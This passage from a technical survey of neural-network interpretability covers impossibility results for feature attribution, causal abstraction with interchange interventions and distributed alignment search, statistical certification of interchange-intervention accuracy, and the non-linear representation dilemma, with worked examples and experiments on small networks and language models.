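- Routes: on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the name movers' queries, and 10 among the inputs to their keys. (A head decides where to attend by comparing queries with keys.) This matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching, though the ranking leaves out layer 0.
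- Token scores: deleting the least relevant tokens first kept the predicted token's probability higher than deleting the most relevant first. The average gap was 0.085, compared with 0.084 for the best rival method and −0.001 for a random order.

However, credit is not the same as causal effect. Components in layer 0 got high credit both on IOI prompts and on control prompts without a repeated name, so they seem to act like a constant bias. Chen and colleagues could see this only because they had matched control prompts. UNPACK also needs choices that the two assumptions do not settle, such as splitting a head's credit equally between its queries, keys and values, though Chen and colleagues report that the results are stable under other choices. The evidence that one graph can serve all three purposes is therefore experimental, with no bound on the error for a new prompt or model.

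### The theorem on complete and linear methods

The single-feature models $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ both go from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 1$, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But the slope at the input is $+1$ for $f$ and $4 - 6 = -2$ for $g$. Someone who infers from the positive score that raising the feature a little will raise the output is therefore right about $f$ but wrong about $g$.

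Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a user wants to tell apart two ways in which the output might depend on feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x$, such as increasing and decreasing. The user applies some rule, possibly a random one, to the attribution scores. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and let the sensitivity be the same for the second behaviour. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

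$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the model already achieves equality.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x$, which a black image or a training set normally does. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to contain functions that have either behaviour near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

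The proof uses a model in which only feature $j$ matters. The two axioms then force feature $j$'s score to be $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline. One can keep $f_j$ fixed near $x$ and change it further away until that average takes any desired value, so any local behaviour can occur with any score. A model that increases near $x$ and one that decreases there can therefore have the same score, and a rule based only on scores must give the same result for both.

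"No better than random guessing" describes the worst case. The theorem only excludes a guarantee for the whole class, so a rule might still work for most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. For the functions $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, input 1 and suitable baselines, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

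They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets and used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image experiments scored single pixels, a finer resolution than most users need.

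There are several ways to avoid the impossibility result. One is to give up the two axioms and use the plain gradient, which detects sensitivity without error if the neighbourhood is small enough. (In the example it correctly gives $-2$ for $g$.) SHAP and Integrated Gradients lack this guarantee even in tiny neighbourhoods, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour near a distant baseline. Another is to replace the rich model class with linear models, for which most methods are correct. Limiting how steep the model can be is not enough, because the proof also works with functions of limited slope.

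Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the end task and query the model directly, without computing attribution scores first. To test whether the output is sensitive to a feature, for example, a user can try random values of that feature near $x$ and see whether the output changes. If the slope of the model's output has a known limit, the probability of missing a real effect shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. For ten features varied together and a slope of at most 1, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a 1% change in output from 5% changes in the features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for questions about a few features.

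### What a local explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, whose first version appeared in 2025, set a much lower bar. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of functions that the user considers possible. After seeing the prediction at $x_0$, the user can narrow this down to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

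and after seeing the explanation to the subset $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ of functions that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if, for a large enough random sample of other points, there is a positive probability that $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ allows fewer combinations of predictions on the sample than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ does.

Most explanations fail even this test when $\mathcal{F}$ is rich. The results cover gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that defines a box around the input where a stated share of points get the same label, and a counterfactual is an input with a different label.

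| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients | Functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and sums of one-feature trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the share is below 100% | Trees of limited depth, or of any depth if the share is 100% |
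| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, or all of these classes if it is the nearest such input |

The impossibility holds for gradients because one can bend a function in a tiny region around $x_0$ to give it any gradient there, without changing its predictions at any of the sampled points. The same construction works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't help. The way to avoid the impossibility is to restrict $\mathcal{F}$ to a less rich class, and the user has to know about the restriction. Probing theory has a similar trade-off, but it limits the complexity of the observer rather than the model.

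The definition counts only functions that an explanation rules out with certainty. A user who thinks sharply bent functions are unlikely could still learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the definition for future work. "Informative" is also a weak standard, because an explanation can meet it by restricting the predictions in one tiny region. The results cover tabular data, not language models.

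### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

So far the model has been fixed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens to a ranking of features when somebody trains the same kind of model again with a different random seed. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- Faithful: it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the higher overall importance.
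- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it orders every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

When two features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, like income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data, a model can rely on either one. The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every model, so it is unfaithful to a model that scores them the other way round.

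Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but whether a given set of trained models has that property is an empirical question. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Their numerical predictions are less reliable. For gradient-boosted trees, they predict that the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the score of the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$ this gives 5.26, but the measured ratios were between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth.

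Under these definitions, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, so the result is less of a three-way trade-off than it looks. If one model scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher, a single ranking faithful to both would have to place each feature above the other. Completeness matters only under a weaker notion of faithfulness, where a ranking may leave a pair tied but must never contradict the model.

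One can rank a single model's features faithfully by giving up stability, so that the ranking may change when the model is retrained. Another option is to give up a strict order that is faithful to each model and average the scores over many models. Caraker and colleagues' method DASH does this and reports ties between features it cannot separate. They recommend at least 25 models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. This takes little compute for small models on tabular data but a great deal for large language models. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the particular model in use. The problem also disappears if the features are uncorrelated or if training always produces the same model.

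### How much masking can reveal

KernelSHAP and LIME learn about a model by masking random sets of features and recording the output. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this as communication over a noisy channel, where the explanation is the message and each masked input is one use of the channel. They assume that the response to mask $Z_t$, a list of zeros and ones, is

$$Y_t = Z_t^\top \Phi + \varepsilon_t,$$

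where $\Phi$ contains the true scores and $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise. If only $k$ of the $d$ features matter, identifying them takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. If each query supplies at most $C$ bits, reliable identification requires roughly

$$T > \frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

queries. For example, picking out 5 relevant features among 100 takes about 26 bits, so at half a bit per query it takes at least 53 queries. With 1,000 features it takes about 43 bits and 86 queries. If all the features matter and the user wants every score to a fixed precision, the required number grows in proportion to $d$.

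The theorem shows that if the task requires more than $C$ bits per query, the probability of an error tends to 1 for any algorithm as the number of queries and the number of candidate explanations grow together. Below $C$, an exhaustive search over all sets of $k$ features eventually succeeds. In simulations with 2 relevant features out of 12, exhaustive search began to succeed close to the predicted number of queries. The sparse regression used in LIME needed more queries, and the ordinary regression behind KernelSHAP needed the most. Some failures of LIME and KernelSHAP are therefore due to their algorithms, since the queries already contained enough information.

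Karakaya and Ercetin also offer this as a reason fine-grained image explanations look noisy. With 800 queries, an explanation based on about 60 image regions located a face, while one based on about 10,000 pixels did not. The model was a formula that summed the brightness of the face region and added noise, so the experiment is only weak evidence about trained networks.

A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so the noise has to represent the network's nonlinearity. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this nonlinearity as Gaussian noise because that is the worst case and gives a lower bound on capacity. But an impossibility result needs an upper bound, because each query could reveal more about a network whose nonlinearity is less harmful than Gaussian noise. The limit is proven for noisy linear models and is only a plausible guide for real networks.

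Within the theorem's assumptions, a user can ask for fewer relevant features, group the input into larger parts or make more queries. The bound does not apply to a user who has the network's parameters, because they can compute gradients and read activations instead of relying on masked queries. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies if they use those gradients to compute Integrated Gradients scores.

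## Causal abstraction as a common language

Someone who has a network's parameters can test hypotheses about its internal steps as well as score its inputs. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a hypothesis is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2025) extends this theory and uses it to describe more than ten existing methods, including patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

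### Causal models and the abstraction condition

A deterministic causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism $\mathcal{F}_X$ is a function that computes $X$ from other variables. A neural network fits this definition if we treat its neurons as variables, and a short program does if we treat its intermediate results as variables. A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants and leaves the others unchanged. Let $\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_i)$ be the values of all variables in model $\mathcal{M}$ after intervention $i$.

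Comparing a network $\mathcal{L}$ with an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ requires two translations. The map $\tau$ turns neuron values into values of the algorithm's variables, and the map $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

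Intervening on the network and then translating the result (left) must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm (right).

For networks, researchers usually use constructive abstraction. They assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and a map from the group's values to the variable's values, and ignore the remaining neurons. These choices determine $\tau$ and $\omega$, and amount to dropping some variables, merging others, and merging values that the algorithm treats as the same.

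Merging variables can fail. In *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, Zhang (2024) recounts a medical example that motivated early work on the theory. Experiments seemed to show that higher total cholesterol both raises and lowers the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol merges two types, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no definite effect unless the amount of each type is specified, so no model with total cholesterol as its only cause can satisfy the condition.

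### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the condition with a network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$, and that a certain group of neurons, $L_1$, holds $S$. One test goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It computes $S = 3$ and outputs 6.
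2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), where $S = 9$.
3. Run it on the base input again with $S$ set to 9. The output is $9 + 3 = 12$.
4. Run the network on the source input and record the activation at $L_1$. Then run the network on the base input, overwrite $L_1$ with the recorded activation, and check whether the output is 12.

An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that $L_1$ carries $z$ as well. A single match is weak evidence, but there are only 1,000 possible inputs, so all one million ordered pairs of base and source can be tested. If the network passes for every pair, and also passes the corresponding tests for a second location that holds $z$, this proves that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

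The same paper uses a tiny network to illustrate the difference between information that can be decoded and information that is used. The network's three hidden neurons hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$, and its output copies the middle one. A probe reads $S$ perfectly from the first neuron, but swapping that neuron's value leaves the output at 6, while swapping the middle neuron's value changes it to 15.

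Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced. For swaps $i$ drawn from a distribution $\mathbb{P}$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\,\text{the network's output under } i \text{ matches the algorithm's output under } \omega(i)\,\big].$$

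If every source is identical to its base, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is simply how often the network and the algorithm give the same output on ordinary inputs. Intermediate IIA scores are common. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers, which simple addition algorithms only partly describe.

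Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tested a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 88.5% accurate. For each variable in a logical algorithm for the task, they tried every swap among 1,000 examples at a range of locations in the model. They then looked for the largest subset of examples within which all swaps succeeded, because the abstraction is exact on such a subset, and found a sizeable one for almost all variables. Probes for the relation between the two sentences' object phrases succeeded at nearly every location they tried, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

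### Variables that share neurons

Assigning each variable its own neurons rules out networks in which variables share them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs $p$ and $q$, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and two neurons:

$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ.$$

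The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The sum is 1.88 if both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network always computes "$p$ and $q$" correctly.

For a base input where only $q$ is true, $h = (-0.34, 0.94)$, and for a source input where both are true, $h_1 = 0.60$. Setting $p$ to true in the algorithm changes its output to "true". Copying $h_1$ from source to base gives a sum of only 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and fails the test. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees recovers exactly $p$ and $q$. Copying $p$ from source to base in these coordinates and then rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs "true" and passes.

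The older theory could not express this swap. Hard interventions set whole neurons to constants, but here both neurons must change by amounts that depend on their current values. If $P$ projects activations onto the directions that carry $p$, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventions that turn old mechanisms into new ones, which they call interventionals. Without further restriction, these would include every possible change to a model, so they require a set of interventionals to behave like hard interventions. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and if two target the same variable, the later one must override the earlier. The digits of a number stored in a single neuron meet both conditions. Setting the tens digit to 7 and the units digit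 to 2 gives the same result in either order, and setting the tens digit again erases the earlier change to it. Geiger and colleagues prove that any invertible re-expression of a model's variables yields new variables that have such interventions and satisfy the abstraction condition. A researcher can therefore apply an alignment map and then group the new coordinates.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the map while keeping the network's weights fixed. It rotates the activations at a chosen location with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves lengths and angles, and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable. It then swaps the values of these coordinates between inputs, rotates back and finishes the run. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to bring the network's outputs closer to those the algorithm predicts.

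Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% IIA on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" when both pairs match or neither does. They also reached 100% on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the language model's supposed entailment variable into separate representations of the two words, so despite the perfect score, it encoded the words rather than the relation between them.

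Whether swaps succeed can depend on the kind of map allowed. In the three-neuron adding network, no rotation makes all the swaps of $S$ succeed, but another invertible map does. It keeps the first neuron $h_1$ and replaces the middle neuron $h_2$ with $h_2 - h_1$, which equals $z$. Setting the first coordinate to 9 while the other stays at 3 gives $h_2 = 12$ after mapping back, so the output is 12. Every other swap succeeds too, even though the output doesn't use $h_1$. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

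### Existing methods in the new terms

Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. Path patching isolates the connection from one component to another. The researcher first computes the value that the receiving component would have if the sending component had its source value and certain other components kept their base values, then inserts only this value into an ordinary run on the base input. In the framework, this is an interchange intervention whose inserted value comes from another interchange intervention.

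Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen set of neurons. In causal abstraction, dropping all other neurons leaves a model whose only variables are the input, the chosen neurons and the output. If the output in this reduced model doesn't depend directly on the input, it follows that the chosen neurons carry the entire effect.

Ablation means overwriting a component with zeros, an average, noise or values from another input. Its high-level model consists of an input, an output and a switch that turns the ablation on or off. The output is whatever the network produces unless the switch is on, in which case it is what the researcher predicts under ablation. In concept erasure, the researcher predicts a specific failure, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs. In circuit analysis, the researcher predicts that the network's behaviour will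 be preserved after all connections outside the circuit are cut. The high-level model has no variable for the concept itself, so success shows that the network uses the concept but not how.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in ways that the hypothesis implies should not affect the output. In the adding network with base input (1, 2, 3), it replaces the activation at $L_1$ with one from a random input that has the same $S$, such as (0, 3, 8). Where the hypothesis has no connection, scrubbing uses activations from arbitrary inputs. It works backwards from the output until it has replaced the input to every connection. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. An interchange intervention, by contrast, changes $S$ and checks a prediction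 about the new output. Because scrubbing never changes a variable in the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues can describe it only with the same on/off model as ablation.

Sparse autoencoders become changes of variables if they reconstruct activations perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that they never do, so the translation is only approximate. Even with better training, many combinations of feature values would correspond to no activation, because the dictionary has more features than the activation has coordinates. Editing one feature, decoding, and encoding the result again may therefore change the other features.

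Steering fits into causal abstraction if one defines $\omega$ on the steering vectors, but $\omega$ then covers activations that no input produces. A set of neurons might have the same value on every input, so that swapping in its value from another input has no effect, and still change the output when steered to a new value. Successful steering therefore does not show how the network normally reasons, although successful interchange interventions do provide a way to control it.

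The two attribution methods fit less well. The fidelity of LIME's local model is a graded form of the abstraction condition in which the only interventions are changes of input. Two networks with the same behaviour and different internal computations would get the same explanation. For Integrated Gradients, take the activation $y$ from the base run as the input and the activation $y'$ from the source run as the baseline. By the completeness axiom,

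$$F(y') = F(y) - \sum_j \phi_j,$$

where $F$ computes the output from the activation. The sum of the scores thus gives the output after a swap. One run of the network with $y'$ inserted gives the same number without an integral, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge.

The individual scores are less informative. In another example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues, a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 using one neuron that holds $3+4$ and another that holds $5+2$. Both neurons get a score of 7, although they play different roles.

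### Derived or only redescribed

| Method | In the framework | What the recasting achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and path patching | Interchange interventions, nested for paths | Exact match |
| Mediation analysis | Chain from input to neurons to output | Full mediation follows from the chain |
| Ablation, concept erasure, circuit analysis | Input, on/off switch, output | Restates the experiment's own prediction |
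| Causal scrubbing | Same on/off model | Restates the score |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change of variables | Holds only with perfect reconstruction |
| Steering | Interventions with their own translation | Restates the result |
| LIME | Graded match of input and output | Exact match, but nothing about internal steps |
| Integrated Gradients | Sum of scores gives a swap's result | Covers the total, not the separate scores |
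| Linear probing | Rotation that isolates the probe's directions | Supplies a hypothesis to test |

For the middle group, the experimenter learns nothing new from the recasting, because the on/off model matches the network if and only if the ablation turns out as predicted. Zhang's judgment that the theory "primarily formalizes existing methods" seems fair for these cases, but it is too harsh for patching and DAS. For those methods, the theory specifies which experiments would establish a claim about an algorithm and explains why swapping individual neurons can miss the algorithm.

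Purely correlational probing remains outside the causal abstraction framework. A linear probe's weights pick out directions, and rotating the activations can turn these into separate coordinates. This gives a candidate location for a variable, which must then be tested with swaps. The same goes for directions from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The framework's main practical benefit is probably that it provides a common test for candidates from these different sources.

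### What a sampled score guarantees

The exact condition covers every intervention in the domain of $\omega$. Geiger and colleagues checked it by computer for a 34-neuron network that they had built by hand to compare two pairs of shapes. There are 81 possible inputs, and the swaps include all 531,441 combinations of one base input and two source inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that even such a check covers only activations that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) expresses this restriction in the language of category theory.

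For larger models, researchers rely on approximate abstraction. It requires a measure of similarity between the two results, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic that summarises the similarities. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores each swap as 1 or 0 and averages the scores. An older definition uses the largest discrepancy instead. A bound on that discrepancy would cover every intervention, but random sampling cannot establish such a bound without further assumptions.

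Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out what sampling does establish. If someone fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured IIA differs from the true average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, 1,000 swaps estimate IIA to within 4.3 percentage points, and narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps. If all 1,000 swaps succeed, an exact calculation puts the failure rate at no more than 0.3%. In the adding task, up to roughly 3,000 of the million pairs could still fail.

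The formula doesn't apply if researchers watch the results come in and stop when they look good. Asiaee gives wider intervals that remain valid in that case. With 5,000 swaps, the simplest version has a margin of 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a fixed sample. A version that adapts to the observed variance needs far fewer runs than the simplest one. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it took 357 runs to certify that patching in a 13-head circuit restores at least 95% of the normal logit difference on average. A three-head circuit reached the same threshold after 840 runs. Since both circuits pass, a certified score does not determine which circuit is right, and Asiaee says explicitly that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

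The guarantee also depends on the chosen distribution of swaps. Asiaee simplified a small digit classifier by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. An agreement rate is therefore well defined only if the paper also reports the swap probability.

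An average can also hide where the failures are. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore searches for subsets of inputs on which all swaps succeed, much like the earlier BERT study. Another approach derives agreement from how much a simplification changes the network's raw scores. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, but the bound holds only when the top answer leads by a clear margin, because near a decision boundary even a tiny change in the scores can change the answer.

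Guarantees for individual interventions need stronger assumptions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) starts with 64 candidate models, repeatedly runs the least demanding intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong answer. Its certificates cover every intervention within a chosen radius, and all of them were correct in the 53,496 runs on image-reading networks where some candidate matched the network. In one group of networks, no candidate matched the network on 8% of the images.

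## Causal abstraction with unrestricted alignment maps

In the three-neuron adding network, swaps of $S$ succeeded only under an invertible map that was not a rotation. The theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this is too permissive. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task if alignment maps may be arbitrarily complex.

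### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a network $N$ and an algorithm $A$ with the same outputs. It states that each layer has an invertible map to new coordinates, and that each of the algorithm's variables can have a coordinate of its own, such that

$$\arg\max_y\, p_N(y \mid x, I_N) = f_A(x, I_A)$$

for every input $x$ and every pair of matching interchange interventions $I_N$ and $I_A$. This includes swaps of several variables at once and nested swaps like those in path patching. IIA is therefore exactly 100%. The theorem does not cover inserted values that no run produces.

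| Assumption | Meaning | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of text and digital images, false if inputs can be any real numbers |
| Input-injectivity | At every layer, different inputs have different activations | True with probability 1 for transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic, but training or ReLU layers could break it |
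| Strict output-surjectivity | At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes it the network's top choice, without a tie | Some language models have tokens that can never come top, though this seems rare |
| Matching order | The network has a neuron for each variable, in an order that fits the algorithm, and a spare neuron in each layer | Easy to meet for a large network and a short algorithm |
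| Task solved | Network and algorithm agree on every ordinary input | Only approximately true of most trained networks |

Sutter and colleagues checked injectivity in a small trained network by running 1.28 million random inputs through it, and repeated this with ten random seeds. No two inputs had the same activations. The proof does not account for rounding, and neither does Pimentel and colleagues' argument about mutual information.

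### How the proof works

Take the digit-adding network again, which computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$. An odd algorithm for the same task computes $W = x - y$ and then outputs $W + 2y + z$. On the base input (1, 2, 3) it gives $-1 + 4 + 3 = 6$. If we swap in $W = 9$ from the source input (9, 0, 0), it gives $9 + 4 + 3 = 16$. The network never computes $x-y$, but the proof's recipe still yields a map under which the swap succeeds:

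1. Only 1,000 activations occur at the chosen layer in ordinary runs, one per input. Give each of them new coordinates, chosen so that no two activations share a value in any coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for $W$. Since it identifies the input, one can work out $x - y$ from it.
3. Copy the first coordinate from the source run into the base run. In the resulting vector, the first coordinate identifies (9, 0, 0) and the others identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we are still free to decide which activation it corresponds to.
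4. The combination identifies both inputs and therefore determines the algorithm's answer, 16. By output-surjectivity some activation makes the network output 16, and because the network is continuous, so do uncountably many activations around it. Choose one that is not yet in use.

Doing this for every pair of different inputs, then extending the map to all remaining activations, makes every swap of $W$ succeed. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry the earlier values forward.

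The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. IIA cannot detect this because it compares only final outputs and, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, does not check the algorithm's inner workings. The coordinate for $W$ also holds the entire input, so its label means very little. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable.

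The construction requires the network to solve the task only on runs where the swap changes nothing. If every test swaps in a value from a different input, the map can supply the right answer even for a network that cannot do the task.

### Small networks

The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons unchanged and only selects some of them. The linear maps are orthogonal matrices, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear maps are RevNets, neural networks that can be inverted exactly. Adding layers or making them wider makes these maps more flexible.

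The first task was hierarchical equality, a task from the original tests of distributed alignment search. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In this version, each object is a vector of four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned the task with over 99% accuracy. For each algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones, where guessing would score about 50%.

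With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, both for the algorithm that computes both equalities and for the one that computes only the left one. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so whether the third layer appears to hold these variables separately depends on the map. Even on a randomly initialised network, IIA with the most complex map exceeded 80% in the best of five runs.

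The one algorithm that did not fit copies the first vector and computes everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The RevNet's limited capacity seems to be the obstacle, since its IIA on its own training data was over 99% with 1,000 training examples but at most 55% with the full training set. To follow this algorithm, a map must distinguish inputs that agree on both equalities, and the trained network represents some of these almost identically. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differ on at least one equality.

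The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute

$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ each state whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes the two "and" terms and then combines them. Another computes $a \vee c$ and then checks $b$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another network to do the same for the second algorithm. Linear maps gave the correct algorithm about 100% in both cases, and the wrong one about 75% and 65%. With RevNets the difference between right and wrong almost vanished. The linear maps had an advantage here, because the training had put the variables into individual neurons, so the result does not show that linear maps would find the right algorithm in an ordinary network.

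### Language models

For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm uses this variable to choose between the two names. They trained each map on a million swaps at the model's middle layer.

With RevNets, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached 100% IIA. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learn the task, but RevNets could still align the algorithm with them, somewhat less accurately after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

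The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet reached nearly 100% IIA at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer RevNets reached 100% only as training advanced. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to access, although a sufficiently complex map can access it even before training.

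The results varied across random seeds. In one of five further training runs, the model never learned the task. In another, the model learned the task, but the RevNet found no good alignment. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they trained the map poorly in that run.

### Are variables stored linearly?

A linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Probing research already faced the same problem in deciding how expressive a probe should be, and intervening on the network does not remove it. The dilemma is more serious if networks often store variables non-linearly.

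The clearest non-linear case comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single state. Csordás and colleagues (2024), as described by Geiger, Harding and Icard, trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the position. The same symbol at two positions lies along the same line, so no rotation can give each position its own coordinates. Sutter and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which non-linear probes recovered sentence structure better than linear probes with the same number of parameters.

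Other apparent examples are weaker. Othello-GPT seemed to store the board non-linearly until researchers tried linear probes for "mine" and "theirs". Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. No single direction can capture these shapes, but a rotation can isolate the circle's plane, and a swap can then replace both coordinates together. The shape does matter for steering. According to the slides *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026), Wurgaft and colleagues found that moving activations along such a curve shifts a model's output smoothly through neighbouring values, while moving them in a straight line makes it jump between non-neighbouring values.

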